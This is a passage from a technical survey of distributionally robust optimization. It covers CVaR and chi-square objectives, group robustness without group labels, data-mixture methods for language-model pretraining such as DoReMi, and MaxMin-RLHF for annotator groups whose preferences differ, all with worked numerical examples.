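Without group labels, we can't compute a group's average loss, but we can bound it. If every group makes up at least 20% of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the average of the highest 20% of losses. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 20%. Making it small keeps the average loss low for every group of at least that size, including groups nobody has identified.

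Suppose ten examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.8. The average loss is 0.5, and the CVaR at level 20% is 1.4 (the mean of the two highest losses).

CVaR is a form of DRO whose ambiguity set caps each example's weight. At level $\alpha$, no example may count more than $1/\alpha$ times its normal weight, which is five times in this case. There is also a formula that uses a threshold $\eta$ instead of weights:

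$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big] \right\}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the examples, $\ell$ is an example's loss, and $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it does not. With $\eta = 0.6$, the two highest losses exceed the threshold by 0.4 and 1.2. The average excess over all ten examples is 0.16, and $0.6 + 0.16/0.2 = 1.4$, as before. A threshold of 0.3 gives 1.6, which is above the minimum.

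### From a chi-square ball to a threshold

Hashimoto and colleagues use a chi-square ball, which limits the average squared change in the weights instead of capping each weight. Normal weights are all 1. The adversary may choose any nonnegative weights $w$ that average 1 and satisfy $\mathbb{E}[(w-1)^2] \le r$, where $r$ is the radius. The worst-case loss is the largest possible value of $\mathbb{E}[w\ell]$, which a short calculation turns into a formula with a threshold:

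1. Because the weights average 1, subtracting $\eta$ from every loss and adding it back changes nothing: $\mathbb{E}[w\ell] = \eta + \mathbb{E}[w(\ell-\eta)]$.
2. Replacing negative differences with zero can only raise the result, so $\mathbb{E}[w\ell] \le \eta + \mathbb{E}[w(\ell-\eta)_+]$.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]}$. Since the weights average 1, $\mathbb{E}[w^2] = 1 + \mathbb{E}[(w-1)^2] \le 1 + r$.

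This bound holds for every threshold, and the best threshold makes it exact:

$$\max_w \mathbb{E}[w\ell] = \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \sqrt{1+r}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]} \right\}$$

The worst-case weights are proportional to $(\ell-\eta)_+$, so examples with losses below the threshold $\eta$ get no weight. For the ten losses and a radius of 5.25, the best threshold is 0.6. The two highest losses exceed it by 0.4 and 1.2, so their weights are in the ratio 1 to 3.

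| Loss | Weight in the average | Weight in CVaR at 20% | Weight in the chi-square worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss up to 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1.8 | 1 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Weighted average loss | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

In practice, one can fix the threshold $\eta$, minimize the average of $(\ell-\eta)_+^2$ by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and tune $\eta$ as a hyperparameter.

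The radius depends on the smallest group to be protected. If a group makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, focusing on it alone never requires a weight above $1/\alpha$. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use a radius of $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$, which is 16 when the group is a fifth of the users. A smaller radius of $1/\alpha - 1$, or 4 in this case, is enough to cover every such group, because weights between 0 and $1/\alpha$ that average 1 have a mean square of at most $1/\alpha$.

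The worst-case loss is close to the worst group's loss when members of each group have similar losses. It can be far higher than the worst group's loss when a group does well on average but has a few members with very high losses, because training concentrates on those few.

### Simulated users and real ones

In the simulated classification task, DRO remained stable and kept an accuracy of about 0.8. Even when the minority made up only 1% of the data, its accuracy was 75%. Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that no group falls below the assumed minimum share if the worst-case loss stays low enough in every round, though they concede this condition is hard to verify in practice.

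They then tested autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. The systems used bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it. The researchers trained them on 366,361 tweets with five different mixes of the two dialects, using average-loss training or DRO. In each of 1,000 assignments, a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one system, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would use its suggestions for their own writing.

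The researchers used the answers to simulate how user numbers would change over time. DRO raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with slightly lower figures for Standard-American English. The evidence for real retention is indirect, because the study assigned the workers a dialect to type and nobody observed them leaving a service. Their comments suggest that they valued completions of slang more than completions of common words, so the training loss did not match satisfaction exactly.

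Hashimoto and colleagues compare their objective to John Rawls's difference principle, which favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group. But they consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the high-loss examples it finds may not correspond to groups that have suffered discrimination.

### General theory and large datasets

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place CVaR and the chi-square ball in one family:

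$$\min_\eta \left\{ \eta + c\,\big(\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^{\,p}\big]\big)^{1/p} \right\}$$

The constant $c$ depends on the radius. Setting $p = 1$ gives CVaR and $p = 2$ gives the chi-square ball, while higher exponents put more emphasis on extreme losses. This emphasis requires more data because the estimate depends heavily on the rarest examples. With $n$ examples, the error in the worst-case loss shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ when $p = 2$ but only as $n^{-1/3}$ when $p = 3$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data in the first case and eight times in the second. Duchi and Namkoong prove that no method can guarantee a better rate.

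In one experiment, they trained linear classifiers on network features of handwritten digits mixed with a few typed ones, without labeling which were typed. When 10% of the training digits were typed, using the chi-square ball lowered the error on typed digits from 2.1% to 0.61%. With 1% typed, the error on typed digits fell from 6.01% to 5.18% overall and from 10.73% to 5.81% on nines. Accuracy on handwritten digits dropped by at most 0.2 percentage points. With no typed digits in training, there were none to reweight and the results were mixed, with the error on typed sixes rising from 35.6% to 38.4%.

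Large datasets create a computational problem because the worst losses in a small random batch are usually less extreme than those in the whole dataset. A batch of ten drawn with replacement from the ten examples above misses the loss of 1.8 about 35% of the time. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) prove in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that this bias shrinks as batches grow. For convex losses, the number of gradient computations their methods need does not depend on the size of the dataset or the number of parameters.

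Levy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, training with batches of 50 to 5,000 examples came within 2% of the optimum with 27 to 36 times less computation than using the full dataset at every step. DRO raised accuracy on the ten worst classes by about 4 points and lowered average accuracy by about 1 point. In a digit experiment like Duchi and Namkoong's, it reduced the worst subgroup's loss by 17.5% to 27% but improved accuracy on that subgroup only slightly. They conclude that DRO mainly helps when success is measured by a continuous loss rather than by the share of wrong answers.

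### When DRO returns the ordinary classifier

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) explains why using the share of wrong answers as the loss is a problem. Suppose classifier A gets 10% of examples wrong, all of them in a group that makes up a fifth of the data, while classifier B gets 12% wrong, spread evenly over all groups. The worst group's error rate is 50% under A and 12% under B. But with a loss of 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, the CVaR at level 20% is 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, so DRO would select A.

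The adversary can only move weight from right answers to wrong ones, so a model's worst-case error rises with its average error until the worst-case error reaches 100%. Hu and colleagues prove this for divergence balls in general. Choosing a model by its worst-case error rate is therefore the same as choosing it by its average error rate.

Training normally uses a smooth loss instead of the error rate, but this does not fully solve the problem. If the model can represent any function and the data distribution is known exactly, DRO still produces a classifier with the lowest ordinary error. Such a model can choose its prediction for each input separately, so it never has to trade one group's accuracy for another's. For limited models, Hu and colleagues prove that any solution DRO training converges to is also a stationary point of average-loss training with a steeper loss, which makes the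 model more sensitive to outliers.

In their experiments with linear models on eight datasets, DRO had a higher average error than average-loss training on every one. Under the worst change in the mix of classes, DRO's error was no lower on six of the eight. Their remedy, a form of group DRO, lowered the worst-case error on seven datasets, but it requires group labels.

Hashimoto and colleagues accept that their bound can be loose for error rates, though it remains a valid upper bound. The objection is also weaker for tasks such as word prediction, where the loss itself matters, and for models too limited to do well on every group. One such model made fewer errors on the typed digits, a minority group, when trained with DRO. But the small accuracy gains that Levy and colleagues found are more consistent with the objection.

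### Training on mistakes

A wrong label also produces a high loss, so DRO may put most of its weight on errors in the data. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. CVaR and the chi-square ball both gave lower accuracy than average-loss training, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. They then trained an ordinary model, deleted the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, both DRO methods became stable and accurate.

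This procedure may also have removed correct but difficult examples, so a second test provides stronger evidence. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned dataset, average-loss training performed only slightly worse, while both DRO methods became much less accurate and less stable.

Their method, DORO, discards a chosen fraction of the examples in each batch, those with the highest losses, and applies DRO to the rest. Discarding the highest of the ten losses above leaves 1.0 and 0.6 as the two worst, with a mean of 0.8 instead of 1.4. Zhai and colleagues report better accuracy and stability than plain DRO on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same kind of filter to a Bayesian version of DRO.

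The user has to choose what fraction of examples to discard. It should be at least the true share of outliers, which is usually unknown. If it is too large, the filter can remove a small minority whose losses are high because the model performs poorly on it.

Some evidence suggests that label noise does less damage than the COMPAS results imply. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives extra weight to high-loss images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Even with 10% or 20% of the labels wrong, this works better than giving extra weight to random images. Its proposed explanation is that the losses of mislabelled images vary erratically during training, while minority examples have consistently high losses. The COMPAS experiment also had 20% label noise but the opposite outcome, so this difference in losses does not always protect DRO.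 *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee under arbitrary label noise, but it covers a single neuron and assumes known groups.

### Groups inferred from a first model's errors

*Just Train Twice* (2021) trains a first model on the average loss with regularization, finds the training examples it misclassifies, and gives them more weight when training a second model. On Waterbirds, if the first model relied only on the background, its errors would identify both minority groups without group labels.

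The list of errors stays fixed while the second model trains, which avoids the instability that constantly changing weights can cause. But the method depends on which examples the first model gets wrong. If that model memorizes its training data, it makes no errors there, so there are no examples to give more weight. A regularized model's errors will also include mislabelled examples, and the second round of training may give those more weight too.

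Other methods use a few group labels. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes one called Spread Spurious Attribute, which trains a model to predict groups from a small labelled set, then applies group DRO to the predicted groups. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, learn a network's features on one part of the data and retrain its classification layer on another. They report that this compares favourably with group DRO and Just Train Twice, including when only the validation set has group labels.

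Just Train Twice also needs group labels on a small validation set. Duchi and Namkoong suggest two ways to choose the settings of a divergence ball without a full set of labels. One is to sort the data by the value to be predicted, split it into five groups, and pick the settings with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. The other is to collect a small sample from a group on which the model is known to perform worse than average, and tune on that. In a simulation, tuning on 100 such examples also gave good results for a more extreme group that never appeared in the training data, while reducing average performance only slightly.

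## Choosing the data mixture for language models

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. The documents come from sources such as web pages, books, code and scientific papers, and developers have to choose the data mixture, which is the share of training text that comes from each source. Developers usually know where each document came from, so they can apply group DRO directly, without extra labeling. Researchers first used DRO to train a model that would do well on many kinds of text. Later they used it to train a smaller model just to find the source weights, which then set the mixture for a larger model.

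### The worst topic

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) showed that extra training data can hurt a language model. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words. When the training text was 10% reviews and 90% news, the perplexity rose to 43. A shortage of reviews can't explain the increase, because the number of review sentences stayed at 500,000 while the amount of news grew. The model did worse on reviews because training minimized the average loss, which came mostly from news.

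Applying CVaR to individual sentences made the model much worse, with a perplexity above 80. The worst sentences were often garbled and unlike any real test text. Oren and colleagues therefore took the worst case over topics instead. They clustered the sentences into ten topics by their words and applied CVaR's cap on weights to each topic as a whole.

Sorting the topics by loss gives the worst-case mixture. Suppose three topics make up 10%, 80% and 10% of the text, with average losses of 40, 30 and 60 per sentence. At a CVaR level of $\alpha = 0.2$, no topic may exceed five times its normal share. The topics with losses of 60 and 40 each get 50%, and the largest topic gets nothing. In practice, every topic was kept at no less than a tenth of its normal weight, because training could otherwise become unstable.

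### Why raw loss misleads

Some text is harder to predict than other text, however good the model. Let $p_z$ be the true distribution of text on topic $z$. Adding and subtracting $\log p_z(x)$ splits the model's expected loss on that topic into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_z}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big] = H_z + \text{KL}(p_z\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The entropy $H_z$ is the loss that a perfect model of the topic would still have. The KL term is the excess loss, the only part that training can reduce. The table shows the losses per word for two sources that the two measures rank in opposite order.

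| Source | Model's loss | Lowest possible loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Reviews | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

News has the highest raw loss, but reviews have the highest excess loss. With softmax weights at an inverse temperature of 2, using raw loss would put 83% of the weight on news, where the model can lower its loss by at most 0.1. Using excess loss would put 77% on reviews. Oren and colleagues found that when they used raw loss, their model concentrated almost entirely on news and did poorly on reviews.

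The lowest possible loss on real text is unknown, so they estimated it for each topic with a bigram model. These estimates are far too high, but if they are too high by the same amount on every topic, the worst mixture stays the same. Uneven errors can change which topic looks worst. If the baseline in the example were 0.2 too high for news and 1.0 too high for reviews, the excess losses would be −0.1 and −0.3, and news would again look worse.

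With the correction, worst-topic training lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points when reviews were 10% of the data. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from another website, which were not in the training data. However, it raised perplexity by about 2 points when the training text contained only reviews and $\alpha$ stayed at 0.2.

### DoReMi step by step

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used the same worst-case objective to choose training data instead of to train the final model. Their method has four steps:

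1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture, using ordinary average-loss training.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with group DRO, using its excess loss over the reference model on each source.
3. Average the source weights over the whole proxy run and discard the proxy.
4. Draw a new dataset in which each source's share equals its average weight, and train a large model on it in the ordinary way.

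During the second step, each batch draws equally from all sources. The algorithm subtracts the reference model's loss from the proxy's loss on every token (a word or piece of a word), replaces negative differences with zero, and averages the results within each source. It then applies the exponentiated-gradient update with a step size of 1. Finally, it blends the new weights with equal weights, giving the equal weights a 0.1% share, so that no source's weight falls to zero.

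DoReMi sets each token's negative differences to zero before averaging, so its signal differs slightly from the plain excess loss. If the proxy's loss is 1 higher than the reference's on half of a source's tokens and 1 lower on the rest, the plain excess loss is zero but DoReMi's signal is 0.5.

A source gains weight if the reference model predicts it well and the proxy does not yet. The excess loss is small for text that is close to random, such as lists of serial numbers, because both models have a high loss on it, and for repetitive boilerplate, because both models predict it easily. If the reference model's own training mixture contained too little of some source, its loss there will be high, and the excess loss will understate how much the proxy could still improve.

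Xie and colleagues partly address this by repeating the procedure, each time training the reference model on the mixture from the previous round. On the GLaM dataset, which Google had used for earlier language models, the weights settled within three rounds. The first round's mixture performed only about as well as equal shares, but the second matched a mixture that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

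### What the mixture changed

The main experiment used The Pile, a public collection of 22 text sources. The reference and proxy models had 280 million parameters each, the final model had 8 billion, and the two small runs took 8% as much computation as the large one. On five question-answering and word-prediction tasks, average accuracy rose from 20.0% with The Pile's default mixture to 26.6%. The large model also matched the default mixture's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000, a reported speedup of 2.6 times.

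The table shows how some of the shares changed, in percent. The last column comes from a second run with a larger proxy.

| Source | Default share | DoReMi, 280M proxy | DoReMi, 1B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2 | 60.6 | 12.0 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 12.5 | 10.2 | 32.9 |
| Wikipedia | 9.2 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| PubMed abstracts | 8.5 | 1.1 | 14.6 |
| ArXiv papers | 10.5 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
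| GitHub (code) | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| PhilPapers | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.6 |

When the large model was trained with the 280M proxy's weights, its perplexity fell on all 22 sources, including those given a much smaller share than before, which is unusual for a worst-case method. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable sources need few examples, that there is little to learn from very unpredictable ones beyond the model's initial guess, and that the freed share of the data goes to sources in between, which help with the others.

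A small example from their appendix shows that the first two effects are enough. Three sources each produce random tokens from a vocabulary of three. The first always produces the same token, the second produces the three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third produces them with equal probability. The learner estimates each source separately, starting from equal probabilities that count as one observation. After $n$ samples, its expected squared error is

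$$\frac{nH + \Delta}{(n+1)^2}$$

where $H$ measures how random the source is and $\Delta$ how far it lies from the initial guess. The values of $H$ are 0, 0.46 and 0.667, and those of $\Delta$ are 0.667, 0.207 and 0. With ten samples per source, the errors are 0.0055, 0.0397 and 0.0551. Dividing the same 30 samples as 12, 18 and 0 lowers them to 0.0039, 0.0235 and 0. Every source improves, but the third does so only because the initial guess was exactly right for it.

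The excess loss is essential to these gains. When Xie and colleagues set the weights using the proxy's raw loss instead, the 280M model did worse than the default mixture on all 22 sources. Its average loss was 2.62, against 2.32 for the default mixture and 2.13 for DoReMi. Its highest loss on any source was 2.66, against 2.39 for the default, even though weighting by raw loss targets the source with the highest loss.

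### Weighted losses first, resampled text later

DoReMi uses its weights to scale each source's loss in the proxy run and to set how much text comes from each source in the final run.

To compare the two, Xie and colleagues trained final models of the same size as the proxy. The table gives the average loss over the 22 sources.

| Size | Default mixture | Proxy (weighted loss) | Final model (resampled text) |
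|---|---|---|---|
| 280M | 2.32 | 2.27 | 2.13 |
| 1B | 1.87 | 2.02 | 1.83 |

At 1 billion parameters, the proxy was worse than the default model on every source, yet its weights still produced a better final model. DoReMi suggests that weighting the loss may be less effective than resampling, and proposes a version of group DRO that resamples. But the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the proxy's weights changed throughout training while the final model used their average, held fixed.

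### Changing the mixture during the final run

Two other methods from 2023 don't use a proxy and instead adjust the sampling while the final model trains. In *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) pruned a model with 7 billion parameters down to 2.7 billion and 1.3 billion by removing layers and other parts of the network, then retrained the smaller models on 50 billion tokens. They needed to adjust the sampling because pruning had damaged some abilities more than others. With the original data mixture, the 1.3B model soon did better than expected on code but lagged behind on C4, a collection of web pages.

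Dynamic batch loading compares the model's loss on held-out text from each source with a target. The target is the loss that a model of the same size would probably reach if trained from scratch, predicted from the losses of larger models in the same family. At regular intervals, the exponentiated-gradient update raises the sampling probability of sources that are still above their targets. A source that has reached its target has an excess loss of zero.

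C4's share of the data rose from 15% to 49%, while that of StackExchange, a set of question-and-answer forums, fell from 2% to 1%. All sources approached their targets at a similar rate, and accuracy on other tasks was higher than with the original mixture. This comparison supports the new mixture but doesn't show that changing the shares during training was better than using the final shares from the start.

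*Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (Albalak, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treats the choice of data source as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one option and sees only that option's payoff. The payoff is the training loss on the chosen source, so the learner picks harder sources more often. In a test on The Pile with a 1B-parameter model, the method took 19% fewer steps to match the final perplexity of a model trained on DoReMi's mixture. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was 28.4%, compared with 27.9% for the DoReMi model. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the perplexity result is more informative.

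The success of raw loss here seems to contradict both Oren and colleagues and the DoReMi experiment. A likely explanation is that the losses affect the bandit method's sampling less and less as training continues. The sampling formula multiplies each source's estimated reward by a factor that, with 22 sources, falls from 0.045 to about 0.0012 over 100,000 steps. By then, the method would sample a source with a loss of 3 only about 3% more often than one with a loss of 2. Albalak and colleagues also report that their mixture ended up closer to equal shares than The Pile's default mixture is. The method therefore comes much closer to equal sampling than to training on the worst source.

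### Whether the weights transfer

DoReMi assumes that weights from a small model suit a large one, but its results only partly support this. Average accuracy of the 8B model was 21.1% with weights from a 70M proxy, 22.5% with a 150M proxy, 26.6% with a 280M proxy and 22.4% with a 1B proxy. All four beat the default mixture's 20.0%, but larger proxies were not always better. The 280M and 1B proxies also gave the most weight to different web sources, as the table of shares shows. Xie and colleagues suggest that the search has several local optima and that group DRO trains larger proxies poorly.

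The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can also matter. Albalak and colleagues first tried DoReMi's published weights, which came from a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 256,000, while their own tokenizer had 50,000. The resulting model had 0.7% worse perplexity than one trained on The Pile's default mixture. With weights the DoReMi team supplied for the smaller tokenizer, perplexity was 2.6% better than with the default. Nobody has yet explained why the vocabulary has this effect.

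Training length is another source of mismatch. In DoReMi's proxy runs, some sources had very high weights at first and lost them within 50,000 steps, so a shorter run would have given those sources a larger average share. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) took mixtures from short runs of several methods and adjusted them during a longer final run. Perplexity improved in 28 of 30 cases, by an average of 1.2 points.

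Papers from 2025 and 2026 disagree on whether data mixtures chosen with small models also suit larger ones. According to *FastMix* (2026), Shukor and colleagues showed in 2025, through theory and experiments, that they do. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found instead that the best mixture changes with model size. Larger models benefited from more text rich in factual knowledge and a smaller share of mathematics and code. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that experiments with tiny models tend to be inaccurate when the goal includes mathematics and code, because these models train too little to show progress on them.

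*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that slightly changing the learning rate of small proxy models can reverse which dataset looks better, and recommends training them with very small learning rates. The paper studies dataset comparisons in general rather than DoReMi in particular, but DoReMi's proxy model also trains with one fixed choice of settings.

### Equal shares and simpler searches

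The simplest alternative to DoReMi is to sample every source equally, which needs no extra training. *Aioli* compared this with several existing mixing methods, including DoReMi, on six combinations of text sources, using models with 160 million parameters. None of the methods beat equal sampling on all six, and the worst result was 6.9 perplexity points worse than equal sampling.

Their explanation concerns how sources affect one another. They write the loss on source $i$ after one more round of training as

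$$L_i^{t+1} = L_i^t - b^t\sum_j A_{ij}^t\,p_j^t$$

where $p_j^t$ is source $j$'s share of the data in round $t$, $b^t$ is a scale factor, and $A_{ij}^t$ describes how much training on source $j$ lowers the loss on source $i$. DoReMi's update corresponds to setting $A_{ij}^t$ to zero whenever $i$ and $j$ differ, as though training on one source never helped or harmed another.

Suppose a round of training on code would lower the loss on code by 0.05 and leave the loss on forum posts unchanged. A round on forum posts would lower the loss on forum posts by 0.02 and on code by 0.04, because many posts discuss programs. Training on forum posts then reduces the total loss more, even if code has the larger excess loss. Chen and colleagues' method estimates these effects during training, and its perplexity was lower than that of equal shares on all six combinations, by an average of 0.27. They judged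 every method by average perplexity, whereas DoReMi minimizes the worst excess loss, so the test doesn't measure how well DoReMi meets its own objective. But DoReMi's main claimed benefit was better average accuracy, and equal shares are a fair comparison on that kind of measure.

An alternative that uses more compute and no worst-case objective has become common since DoReMi. Developers train many small models, each on a different fixed mixture, fit a formula that predicts performance from the mixture, and choose the mixture with the best prediction. RegMix, one of the best-known examples, uses 512 models with 1 million parameters each, as *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes. The small models must rank the mixtures in the same order as a large model would, though their scores can differ.

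Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, tested that condition by training small models and 1B models on the same mixtures. The rank correlation between the small models' scores and the 1B models' scores was above 0.89 when the small models had at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 when they had 1 million, the size RegMix uses. The team used this kind of search to pretrain Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their default is three runs per source plus three more, so a collection with 22 sources would need 69 small runs, while DoReMi needs two.

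In a separate experiment with 1B models and 64 sources, the best mixture in *Olmix* matched the performance of sampling sources in proportion to their size, with about a third of the training steps. *Olmix* also limits how often the training data may repeat and warns that excessive repetition harms performance. DoReMi has no such limit, and its 280M proxy raised the share of PhilPapers tenfold. A small source may not contain enough text for such an increase without repetition.

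The searches also do better in direct comparisons. *RegMix-D* (2026), which extends RegMix with a mixture that changes during training, outperformed human-chosen weights, DoReMi and RegMix on average, even with only 128 small models. According to the FastMix paper, searches such as RegMix are generally stronger and more stable than methods that adjust the mixture during training, but they require much more compute. DoReMi has an advantage when developers have no test tasks to optimize for, since it needs only the text and its source labels.

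## Preference tuning for groups of people who disagree

After pretraining, developers tune a language model on human preferences with RLHF or DPO. Annotators do not all want the same answers, but standard preference tuning treats their choices as noisy measurements of one shared preference. Two methods from 2024 apply the worst-case objective to groups of people rather than sources of text. MaxMin-RLHF learns a reward model for each group, while Group Robust Preference Optimization changes the DPO loss.

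### What one reward learns from two groups

Suppose two groups of annotators compare a detailed answer with a brief one. The first group, with 80% of the annotators, prefers the detailed answer 90% of the time. The second, with the other 20%, prefers the brief answer 90% of the time. The detailed answer then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the pooled comparisons.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that the first is preferred to the second. The detailed answer's reward is 2.20 higher than the other answer's for the majority and 2.20 lower for the minority. A reward model fitted to the pooled data estimates a difference of 1.05 in favor of the detailed answer, which is too small for the majority and has the wrong sign for the minority.

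Tuning then widens the majority's advantage. It maximizes the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model $\pi_0$, and the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. If the original model writes both answers equally often, the tuned model writes the detailed one 89% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.5 and almost always when $\beta$ is 0.1.

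Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a general version of this result. Let $\eta(u)$ be group $u$'s share of the annotators. The authors measure disagreement between groups by total variation distance, which for one pair of answers is the difference between the two groups' probabilities of preferring the first. They show that the parameters $\phi^*$ of the pooled reward model differ from the parameters $\phi_u^*$ that fit group $u$ alone by at least

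$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

Here $D$ bounds the size of the reward model's features, and $\epsilon$ measures how much the group's preferences differ from everyone else's. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them, which is 0.8 in the example. The product $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ is 0.64 for the minority and 0.16 for the majority. These equal the distances from the pooled probability of 0.74 to the groups' own probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90.

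A second theorem extends the result to the tuned policy. Its alignment gap is the score that a policy tuned for group $u$ alone would reach, minus the score of the pooled policy, where the score is group $u$'s own reward minus the KL penalty. The theorem gives

$$\text{gap} \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{D^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix and $L$ is a constant from the proof. The bound rises as a group becomes smaller or more distinctive. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in fixed features. Its outline also goes through the square of the reward mismatch, although the stated bound is linear in $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$, so the direction of the effect is more secure than the exact formula.

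Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for a single reward, but part of the difficulty would remain with any number of reward models. If two groups want different answers to the same prompt, any policy that treats them alike falls short of what at least one group wants. Chakraborty and colleagues accept that learning several rewards does not settle which policy to choose, and add a rule for choosing it.

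### A reward model for each group

The rule is the egalitarian principle from social choice theory, which tells a society to maximize the utility of its worst-off members. For a language model, the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\; \min_u\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$. Developers often lack group labels, so MaxMin-RLHF infers the groups from the annotators' choices. It uses a form of the expectation-maximization algorithm, which alternates between two steps after the developer has fixed the number of groups:

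1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices together.
2. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it.

Suppose an annotator has made three choices. Reward model A gives those choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and model B gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. The products are 0.216 for A and 0.168 for B, so the annotator joins A's group. Because this method combines each annotator's choices, the data must record who made each comparison and include several from each person.

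The algorithm then tunes the policy iteratively. At each iteration, it estimates every group's expected reward under the current policy, picks the group with the lowest, and improves the policy for that group with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy. It gives all the weight to the current worst group instead of shifting weight gradually with the exponentiated-gradient update that made group DRO stable on images.

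### Results for majorities and minorities

In a small test, GPT-2, an early language model, continued film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive reviews, and a minority of 20% preferred short ones. Tuning with a single reward produced reviews that were very positive but longer than the minority wanted. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. However, the two groups' preferences did not conflict. The majority was indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment, so one review could satisfy both.

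The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and three datasets that each mixed two groups with different preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators. Chakraborty and colleagues first fitted a single reward model to different mixes of the two groups from one dataset and measured how often it ranked pairs of answers correctly.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
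|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A 2:1 ratio of majority to minority was enough to bring accuracy for the minority below the 50% expected from guessing. Raising the ratio further did not improve accuracy for the majority.

The clustering algorithm assigned every user correctly after four iterations when the training data contained equal numbers from both groups. The next table shows the percentage of comparisons each tuned model won against the original Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 judging according to each group's preferences. Group A is the majority wherever the ratio is uneven.

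| Dataset and group | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward, 1:1 | One reward, 2:1 | One reward, 6:1 | One reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, group A | 57.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 54.8 | 55.1 |
| P1, group B | 60.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 45.1 |
| P2, group A | 54.5 | 53.7 | 55.6 | 52.1 | 54.0 |
| P2, group B | 56.0 | 54.0 | 51.7 | 49.4 | 46.0 |
| P3, group A | 57.8 | 55.9 | 55.6 | 58.1 | 56.0 |
| P3, group B | 55.6 | 52.6 | 48.9 | 46.7 | 45.0 |

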